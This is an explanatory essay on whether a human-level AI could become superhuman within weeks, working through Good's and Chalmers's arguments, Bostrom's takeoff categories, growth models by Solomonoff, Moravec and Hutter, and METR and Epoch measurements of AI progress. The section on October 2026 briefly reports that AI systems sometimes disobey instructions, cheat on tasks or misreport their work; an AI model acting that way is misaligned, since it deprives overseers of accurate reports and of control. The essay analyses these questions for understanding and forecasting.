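# Could a human-level AI become superhuman within weeks? Compounding self-improvement and the limits of algorithmic search

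## What does "superhuman within weeks" mean?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that would follow if AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems, which then did the next round of research. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. The idea is about sixty years old, but for decades people discussed it mostly on internet forums and in popular books, which the philosopher David Chalmers regretted in *The Singularity* (2010). Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the leading AI companies now aim to automate their own research and development.

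In the boldest version of the idea, an AI goes from human ability to something far beyond it within weeks. In his short essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) described a machine that writes a smarter version of itself, which writes a smarter one still, with each cycle shorter than the last. Within weeks or hours, this would produce a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant domain. He offered this as one type of scenario and allowed that the transition might instead be gradual.

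"Superhuman within weeks" combines a claim about how large the gain would be with a claim about how quickly it would come, and either could be true without the other. AI might far surpass people, but only after forty years of steady work. It might also double its research speed in a fortnight and then stall slightly above the best human researchers. Evidence for a large gain therefore need not be evidence for a quick one. Chalmers, for instance, thinks it unlikely that human brains come near the physical limits of information processing. This is a reason to expect plenty of room for improvement beyond human level, but it doesn't help predict when machines would achieve it.

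The answer also depends on how we define the start and end points, human-level and superhuman AI. Human-level AI is a system that does intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as a skilled person and at an affordable cost. Cost matters because a system that ties up a data centre for a month to do one day's work would speed up research very little. A superhuman system is clearly better than the best people, either in a named field or in nearly all fields. Chess programs passed the best players long ago without bringing general superiority any nearer, and Chan and colleagues think that AI could likewise become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it does so in nearly all fields.

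### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of compounding self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine "could design even better machines", and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

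Good applies "unquestionably" only to the step from a machine that can design better machines to a runaway series of them. He was less certain that anyone would build the first such machine, though he thought it more probable than not before the year 2000. His argument gives no duration, and it starts from a machine already far above every human being, so it doesn't cover the climb from human level to that point.

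Chalmers argues that the series should continue. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can design something more intelligent than anything people can design, including itself, since people designed it. The same reasoning applies to its successor. The argument implies an unending series but doesn't determine the size of the steps. Say the first successor improves on the original by 10%, the next adds another 5% of the original level, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine then surpasses its maker, but the total gain never exceeds 20%.

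Chalmers needs further premises to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. He distinguishes three stages: AI at least as intelligent as an average person; "AI+", which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person; and "AI++", which is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that each stage will lead to the next "soon after", unless disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops it. By "soon after" he means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable and mentions that some people would say days for the last step. His sympathetic reconstruction of Good's argument therefore does not establish "weeks" on its own.

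### How fast is a fast takeoff?

Writers on the subject call the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorted takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter. "Weeks" falls between fast and moderate. In a discussion for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead defined a fast takeoff as one that takes months, weeks or days, and a slow one as one that takes years or decades. A forecast of "fast takeoff" can therefore mean minutes or months, depending on whose definition the forecaster uses. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" even more loosely, for any AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less,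 so a person can consistently expect an intelligence explosion while denying that AI will become superhuman within weeks.

Bostrom himself thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, without excluding a slow one. His reasoning rests on a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes. Bostrom modeled the rate of improvement as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. He expected optimization power to rise once AI reached human level, because success attracts money and people, and to rise faster after the "crossover", the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. He expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall. If both expectations are right, progress accelerates.

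The guide's author laid this out as a chain of ten statements and did not think it held. One of Bostrom's examples of low recalcitrance was a human-level machine that becomes much more capable by quickly reading the whole internet. A comment under the guide objected that a machine would probably have done that reading before it reached human level. Later events support the objection, since AI companies have relied heavily on internet text to get their systems this far. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. That source of a sudden jump looks largely used up, but Bostrom's case rests mainly on rising effort, which does not depend on it.

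### Faster, more numerous, better

A machine could surpass people by thinking faster, by working as many copies, or by thinking better. Bostrom's book calls these speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, the same reading group's guide to the preceding chapter, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

Speed and extra copies do not substitute freely for one another. For example, someone who works at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only somewhat sooner than one. Extra copies help most when a job splits into parts that workers can do at the same time.

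According to the book, machine components run at ten million times the speed of neurons. But a program that needs a very large number of component steps for each thought loses much of that advantage.

The number of AI researchers could grow abruptly. Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers' worth of work one company's computers could support if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as present systems. They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives about 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow a factor of ten either way, for a range of 2 million to 200 million. On that estimate, the AI workforce would be superhuman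 in size on its first day, even if no single AI were better than a skilled person.

What such a crowd could achieve is much less certain. Its members would duplicate one another's work, and some problems can't be solved until others are. Chan and colleagues add that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

Better thinking is the last of the three and the hardest to measure. Ten times the speed or ten times as many copies is easy to define, but there is no agreed definition of thinking that is ten times better. Better thinking also requires someone, human or machine, to find a better design, whereas a company can add copies by buying hardware or cutting running costs.

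### Compute, efficiency and doubling

Most current AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting those numbers, using a huge quantity of examples, until its outputs improve. The largest training runs can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, which is already longer than "weeks". Running the model means applying the finished numbers to a new question, which happens every time someone uses the system.

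Both consume compute, the computing power that companies use to train AI systems, run them and carry out experiments. Algorithmic efficiency, written A in formulas, measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches last year's test scores with half the compute, A has doubled. A gain in training efficiency lets a company train a more capable model on the same machines, while a gain in running efficiency lets it run more copies. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to combine training and running efficiency in a single number, which affects every formula containing A.

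A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, but only about 4% in a week, and it takes some thirteen months to grow tenfold. Growing tenfold in six weeks would require a doubling time of about 13 days. Steady exponential growth can therefore produce enormous changes and still be far too slow to support the claim about weeks.

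### When problems outgrow computers

The case against a rapid explosion draws on a different kind of growth, the increase in a computation's running time with the size of the problem, n. Comparing every name on a list of n names with every other takes roughly n² steps. Trying every possible selection from n objects takes 2ⁿ steps, because each object is either in or out. The table shows how long each would take on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

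| Size n | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 20 | 0.4 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

Better hardware helps little with the right-hand column. In the same time, a computer a million times faster can handle lists a thousand times longer with the n² method, but only about 20 more objects with the 2ⁿ method. A better algorithm, if one exists, can replace the fast-growing formula with a slower-growing one, which no hardware can do.

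Some problems may have no fast method. Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. One example is deciding whether some selection from a long list of large whole numbers adds up exactly to a given target. A computer can quickly check a proposed selection by adding it up, but finding one may require searching a vast number of combinations. No one has found a fast method that solves every case of any NP-hard problem exactly, and most experts doubt that one exists, but no one has proved that it doesn't.

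A problem that is hard to solve exactly in all cases may still be easy to solve approximately or in many ordinary cases. Most hardness results concern the worst case, meaning the most difficult inputs of a given size. The selection problem, for example, is trivial if the target is one of the numbers on the list. Finding the shortest route through many stops is NP-hard, but delivery firms plan good routes every morning because a slightly longer route will do. Some problems in the design of AI systems are also NP-hard, and how much that limits an AI researcher depends on whether the researcher needs exact answers to the worst cases or decent answers to ordinary ones.

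### Where AI stood in October 2026

By early October 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them, but they did not run AI research unaided. Anthropic, a leading developer, put their share of its approved code at over 80% in May, and reported that by August they were completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. These are Anthropic's own counts, repeated in a paper by Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic or OpenAI. The paper also lists weaknesses that keep people involved. AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level at which an intelligence explosion would start, but think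 newer systems are probably getting close.

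## What follows if machine intelligence doubles at a fixed rate?

The simplest argument that machines will far surpass human ability extrapolates a trend. For decades the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled roughly every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Writers often use the name more loosely, for a doubling of computing speed or of computing power per dollar every 18 months or two years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the extrapolation. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) traced the optimism of the time to a belief that a single computer would match the raw computing power of a human brain within 20 to 30 years, and that software would not lag far behind.

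If the trend continues past human level, a machine that matches one person should be worth two people after one doubling and about a thousand after ten. A quantity with doubling time D grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) over a time t. With a doubling time of 18 months, ten years allows 6.7 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 100. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is close to recent estimates for AI progress, three years allows eight doublings, or growth by a factor of 256.

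| Doubling time | Growth in four weeks | Growth in three years | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.7% | 2.8-fold | 13 years |
| 18 months | 3.6% | 4-fold | 10 years |
| 4.5 months | 15% | 256-fold | 2.5 years |
| 4.2 days | 100-fold | about 10⁷⁸-fold | 4 weeks |

Only the last row shows an enormous gain within weeks, and only if intelligence itself is what doubles. Its doubling time of 4.2 days could not plausibly hold steady, because after three years the gain would approach the number of atoms in the observable universe. A hundredfold gain in a month would therefore require either doublings that start out slow and speed up, or a sudden burst that soon ends.

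Economic history is one reason to think growth rates can jump. Hutter quotes estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson suggested that a similar jump could produce an economy that doubles every month, or possibly every week. Weekly doubling would multiply output by 16 in four weeks. But two past jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and they were jumps in the growth of total output, which can rise because there are more workers and machines, even if none of them is more intelligent.

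### When the researchers run on the chips

The doublings do get shorter if the machines themselves carry out the research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded an AI research institute, made this argument in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, in a passage that Hutter reprints. Suppose that engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once AIs can do the same work as the engineers, the AIs take two years over the next doubling. They then run on chips that are twice as fast, so they fit two years of work into one calendar year. The following doubling takes six months, then three months, then six weeks. The intervals add up as

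2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and in the model computing speed passes every finite level before the four years are over. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

Even here, "weeks" describes only the end of the process. The first five doublings take three years and ten and a half months, and bring the machines to 32 times their original speed. The later doublings take the remaining 46 days. The whole series takes twice as long as its first doubling, so a first doubling of 4.5 months would put the end nine months away. To get from human level to a hundred times human speed in four weeks, the first doubling would have to take about two weeks. That is longer than the 4.2 days that a fixed rate requires, but still only about a tenth of 4.5 months. A first doubling that short would need another cause, such as the sudden arrival of the millions of AI researchers that Chan and colleagues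 estimate.

Hanson (1996) replied to a version of the argument on an internet mailing list. He objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why computer power should double every two subjective years (years of work as the machines experience them). If each doubling takes more work than the last, the intervals between doublings shrink more slowly or don't shrink at all.

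Two years later, in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) conceded much of this. He had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, and it was not plausible as a scenario, since nothing justified continuing the 18-month doubling forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human engineers. He still considered it pessimistic because it left out new kinds of hardware and increases in intelligence as opposed to speed. He guessed that the singularity would come between one hour and one year after the first AI with better-than-human scientific ability. He based this range on what he called an amateur's grasp of fast hardware and gave no calculation.

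The argument also depends on how much of the work the computers do. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers having to work with computers from 1998. He thought it would be badly wrong to expect their progress to slow all the way to the 1998 rate. People do much of the thinking in chip design, so better computers speed up only part of the job. The intervals between doublings keep halving only if machines do all of the work, including manufacturing.

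### Solomonoff's model

The idea is older than Yudkowsky's essay. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits it to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, and presents it with the same intervals of two years, one year and half a year. Solomonoff's published version, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is slower and more careful. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when only humans do the research, and that someone has to buy the machines that join them.

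His model has two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = k·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including people and machines, as a multiple of its starting size. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. In the first equation, the community grows faster when spending is higher or machines are cheaper. In the second, machines get cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set k to 0.173 per year, which gives the usual four-year halving of costs when c is 1. When c reaches 2, costs halve in two years.

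Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = k(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term makes the community grow ever faster, and for any positive spending c reaches infinity in a finite time. With R = 1, which would buy the equivalent of the entire human computer science community in one year at starting prices, Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.62 years. It would take 11.11 years at a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years at a hundredth. Cutting the budget by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the falling price of machines.

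Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, his figure for the whole field, would cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from about 2025 gives R = 0.1 and puts the infinity date about 11 years later. "Though infinity is a bit high," he wrote, he considered a growth factor of at least 100 very likely in that time. In his equations, c passes 100 only about six weeks before the infinity date, after more than a decade of slower growth, so even a model with a mathematical singularity can predict a wait of years for a hundredfold gain.

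He also warned that infinities of this kind usually show where equations stop being valid. He thought the weak point was the assumption that costs would keep falling exponentially. They had done so only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and his only basis for expecting more was faith in past performance. In an afterthought, however, he added that a machine with n times the capacity of one person might be far more than n times as productive, because its parts could share everything they know, whereas two scientists have to share knowledge by talking.

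### How strong does the feedback have to be?

Solomonoff assumed that a larger community improves computers in proportion to its size. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (1999) tested how far he could weaken such assumptions and still get a singularity. He began with V = e^W, where V is computer speed and W is the world's knowledge, so each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by a fixed factor. One discovery might halve the number of steps in a computation, and another might fit twice as many circuits on a chip. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, but if computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite at a finite date.

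Moravec thought V = e^W was surely too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it, so he tried much weaker links between knowledge and speed. If speed is only proportional to knowledge (V = W), progress is exponential and there is no singularity. The singularity returns if speed grows with the square of knowledge (V = W²), which he justified by supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. This surprised him, because he had expected so mild an assumption to give growth without a singularity.

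Suppose each generation of machines designs the next, and the nth generation is n times as fast as the first. If the first takes a year, the later ones take half a year, a third, a quarter and so on. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, so the machines' speed never becomes infinite at any particular date. If the nth generation is instead n² times as fast, the sum is 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, and speed would become infinite after about 1.64 years.

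Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, located the boundary more exactly. He let a quantity x grow at a rate equal to x raised to some power. Growth is exponential when the power is exactly 1, but x reaches infinity at a finite date if the power is even slightly higher. That date recedes as the power approaches 1. If x initially grows at a pace that would double it every 18 months, it reaches infinity in 2.2 years with a power of 2, in 22 years with a power of 1.1, and in more than two centuries with a power of 1.01. Moravec also found an intermediate case. When the rate is x(1 + log x), x grows as the exponential of an exponential, which is far faster than any ordinary exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

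According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred the in-between kind of growth because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Whether the curve reaches infinity matters little, though, to whether AI could become superhuman within weeks. A curve that reaches infinity in 22 years grows more slowly over the next few years than one that doubles every 4.5 months. The general equation for such growth has an exponent that researchers can try to measure, and much of the disagreement about AI is about the value of that exponent.

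### Is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

Moore's law and the equations of Solomonoff and Moravec all deal with the speed or price of computing. Hanson objected that this is not smartness, and his objection became the subject of Hutter's paper. Hutter asked whether the faster of two programs that always give the same answers is more intelligent. He distinguished a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, and argued that the first could happen without the second.

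Hutter imagined a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If someone speeds up the minds and their world together, the inhabitants think the same thoughts in the same order, and the only change they can notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra computing power is used to add more minds instead, each mind stays as limited as before. The larger society may invent more per year, and might count as a kind of superorganism, but Hutter saw no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent it is.

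The more relevant case for AI research is a mind that speeds up while its surroundings don't. It has more time to think between observations, which Hutter expected to improve its decisions. But it also receives less information for each hour of its own thinking, and there may be a limit to how much it can learn from that information. An AI researcher working at a hundred times human speed would be in this position whenever it had to wait for an experiment. It could plan the experiment carefully and prepare for every result, but eventually it would need the actual result.

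More computing power also helps only if a program can use it. Hutter noted that many AI methods give better answers the longer they run. Some eventually find the best answer to well-defined search and planning problems, but on realistic learning problems they tend to level off below it. He thought an intelligence explosion was implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. His view conflicts with many current forecasts, which rely on better algorithms running on machines companies already own. However, he gave little argument for this view, and doubling algorithmic efficiency has much the same effect as doubling hardware, for as long as such efficiency gains can be found.

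Intelligence may be able to grow as well as speed. Hutter observed that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs are more intelligent than worms. He saw no good reason to think that people are near the top of the scale, though he couldn't rule it out. He was unsure whether the scale has a top and what numbers to put on it. In noughts and crosses, nobody can play better than a perfect player, however fast they think. Chess also has a perfect strategy, although no practical computer could calculate it. Hutter and a colleague had earlier defined general intelligence as average performance over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. On that measure, every agent scores between zero and one, and an ideal agent that no computer can fully run has the highest score.

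Rescaling a bounded score can make steady progress look like an explosion. Suppose perfect chess counts as 1, and a program's strength I rises steadily from 0 towards 1 over a year. The same program measured by 1/(1 − I) scores 10 at I = 0.9 and 100 at I = 0.99, and its score goes to infinity as the year ends, though it plays exactly the same games. Hutter found the first scale more natural, since a program at 0.999 plays only slightly better than one at 0.998. But he allowed that tiny differences near the top might decide who wins, as split seconds do in sport.

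### Is chess progress linear or exponential?

The Elo scale, which measures playing strength in chess, raises this problem. A given difference in rating always means the same odds of winning. A 100-point lead gives an expected win rate of 64%, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. The computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (Princeton CITP) that the ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. He took this as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

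Ord replies that the straight line comes from the scale. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. Adding 400 points multiplies strength by ten. The same steady progress against a fixed opponent looks like this:

| Elo lead over the opponent | Odds of winning | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
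| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Progress is linear in the first column, exponential in the second, and levels off in the third, and all three descriptions are correct. The claims "machine intelligence doubles every 18 months" and "machine intelligence improves only linearly" therefore have no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale. Felten's observation shows that each further step in Elo required multiplying the computing power, but not that the steps were small, because that depends on how much a step matters.

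Ord adds that a singularity on one scale is still a singularity after many changes of scale. If a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm, so two people who disagree about whether to use Elo or odds will still agree about whether there is a singularity, though they may disagree about whether growth is faster than exponential. This no longer holds when one scale has a ceiling and the other doesn't, as with Hutter's two chess scores.

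A quantity can also grow to infinity while measuring only part of what people mean by intelligence. Ord suggests that a system with unlimited computing power might still do poorly in fields where no automatic check can tell good work from bad, because so much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers. The safest quantities for the fixed-rate argument have a natural unit, so it makes sense to say that they double. Examples are operations per second and the compute needed to reach a given test score. But these measure the inputs to intelligence and how much compute a given level of it requires, so a further argument has to connect them to what a machine can do.

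### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability in hours, another natural unit. It gives the systems a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time. A system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and it may fail at a task that takes a person ten minutes.

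The horizon has grown quickly. METR (2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In spring 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most the tasks could measure. The doubling time has also shortened. In METR's January figures, it averaged about six and a half months since 2019 but only about three months since 2024, and later estimates put the recent doubling time at about four months.

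Ord compares the horizon to a standard engineering measure, the average time a machine runs before it fails. If an AI makes fatal mistakes at random, on average once in every ten hours' worth of human work, it completes one-hour tasks about 90% of the time and has a 50% horizon of about seven hours. If the rate falls to one mistake in a hundred hours, the horizon grows to 69 hours, but success on one-hour tasks rises only to 99%. With no fatal mistakes, the horizon becomes infinite, and the system is perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It might still be slow to learn from new experience or poor at original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems. An infinite horizon also wouldn't by itself shorten a round of AI research, since the horizon measures how long a task the system can handle, not how fast it works.

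Equal ratios on this scale don't always represent equal difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model that improved at a constant pace would move quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range, so its doubling time would seem to shorten and then lengthen again.

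The trend is more robust than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the trend allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Such an error multiplies every human time by the same number, which moves the whole line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, so the doubling time could be wrong if, for example, METR had stronger people do the harder tasks. The published data don't allow a test of this.

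METR has since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes abilities relevant to AI research as both improving fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse where success takes judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to fixing a program that either runs or doesn't.

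Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and argues that the benchmark horizon is misleading even for ordinary research work. Using data from inside OpenAI, he finds that the length of real research tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The data cover only a few months and may also reflect which jobs employees choose to hand over. But they come from the work an intelligence explosion would have to automate, and they are a good reason not to treat a four-month doubling of the METR horizon as a four-month doubling of research ability.

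### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other widely used measure of general progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index, rises in a nearly straight line. The research institute Epoch AI builds it by combining results from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. Epoch estimates an ability number for each model and a difficulty number for each benchmark, and the model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve based on the gap between them. Elo ratings work in much the same way, with an opponent in place of the benchmark. Each additional point on the index multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, so an exponential improvement in those odds appears as a straight line.

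On Epoch AI's index, the best model scored about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Since September 2024 the top score has risen by about 14 points a year. The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so the rise from 150 to 167 doesn't mean that the best model became 11% more intelligent, and nobody can read a doubling time off the index. A straight line on it is compatible with either explosive or slow progress on another measure.

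A change of slope is more informative, and METR reported one in November 2026 after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate includes unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still support a case for one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged rate.

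The bend could partly be an effect of the scale, if the benchmarks that separate recent models are easier to improve on than their fitted difficulty suggests. If the bend is real, and AI progress with a doubling time of 4.5 months sped up by the same factor, the doubling time would fall to about 2.4 months and the gain in four weeks would rise from 15% to 31%.

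## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

A better AI researcher finds improvements faster, but the improvements that remain may be harder to find. Self-improvement speeds up if the extra ability outweighs the extra difficulty, and fades if it doesn't. Chalmers based his argument for superintelligence on an optimistic assumption that he called the proportionality thesis: whenever a designer becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing intelligent machines grows in the same proportion. Under this assumption, a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a successor that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and that successor can do the same.

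At 10% a step, 49 generations multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold, so the thesis only has to hold for that many generations of one workable type of AI. It doesn't specify how long a generation takes. 49 generations take 49 years at a year each, or seven weeks at a day each. If every generation takes equally long, growth is exponential with a constant doubling time. For self-improvement to speed up, the generations have to get shorter or the steps larger.

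### Where the chain could break

Chalmers discussed three "structural obstacles" to the thesis. People may already be close to the upper limit of intelligence. More intelligent systems may be possible but beyond our ability to build. Or returns may diminish, as in the earlier series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% gains.

He doubted that people are near the limit. He also thought they could build something better than themselves, at least in abilities such as programming, because programmers can improve almost any program. A designer who improves a system only in small steps might get stuck at a design that no small change improves. But he pointed out that a mind can be changed in very many directions, and that a designer can also jump to a quite different design.

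He considered diminishing returns the most serious of the three. He answered that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation. As evidence, he argued that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer when an average person would design nothing important. The example is weak because the thesis is about the intelligence of what a designer produces, and Turing's computer, though a great invention, was not more intelligent than Turing.

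The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. In a reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers answered that his argument requires each generation to improve on the last by at least a fixed amount, which rules out such a series. This defends the argument's logic, but McDermott doubted that real improvements would stay above that minimum. Chalmers agreed that this assumption needed careful study and thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it. He was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

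A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. The parody defines a superteacher as someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the capacity of the human brain limits what any teacher can achieve. AI designers don't face that brain limit, since they can change the machine itself. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't establish an explosion.

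Hardware history doesn't settle the matter either. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, while the intelligence of computers grew far less. That is evidence about how much intelligence extra hardware produces, but the proportionality thesis is about how much design ability extra intelligence produces, and that return could be higher or lower.

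### Returns on reinvested thinking

An AI can use its thinking to get faster hardware, more hardware or better algorithms, each of which lets it think more. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the size of this return as the central question. It uses the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in 1942, as an illustration. Each neutron in the pile of uranium and graphite led on average to k new neutrons. The reaction would have died out with k below 1, but k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

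He then described three possible outcomes for AI:

- In a "fizzle", k is below 1, because each further step in performance takes exponentially more work. If a million units of work buy six units of improvement (the logarithm of a million), adding those six units to the original million buys only about 0.000003 more.
- In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy already consists of intelligent people who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI gradually raises the growth rate as it takes over more of the work.
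- In an "explosion", k is far above 1, and the AI can reinvest its gains at once, without waiting for new chip factories.

The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction can mislead, because a constant k above 1 means that improvement sustains itself, not that it speeds up. Growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time, and even a nuclear bomb, with a k of perhaps 2.3, just has a very short one. The doubling time also depends heavily on how long each round takes. The Chicago pile was slow because it depended on a small share of neutrons that arrived late. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. The online essay *Why AI may not foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff) objects that the pile is therefore no guide to the timescale of AI. It adds that an AI that runs out of quick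 insights could keep progressing through slower, more exhaustive search, whereas a nuclear reaction would die out.

Yudkowsky drew his evidence for high returns from human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution didn't need exponentially more effort for each further gain. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself. *Why AI may not foom* objects that evolution enlarged brains and rewired them at the same time, so we can't tell from the fossil record how much of the return came from better mental software and how much from a bigger brain. An AI confined to its existing machines can improve only its software.

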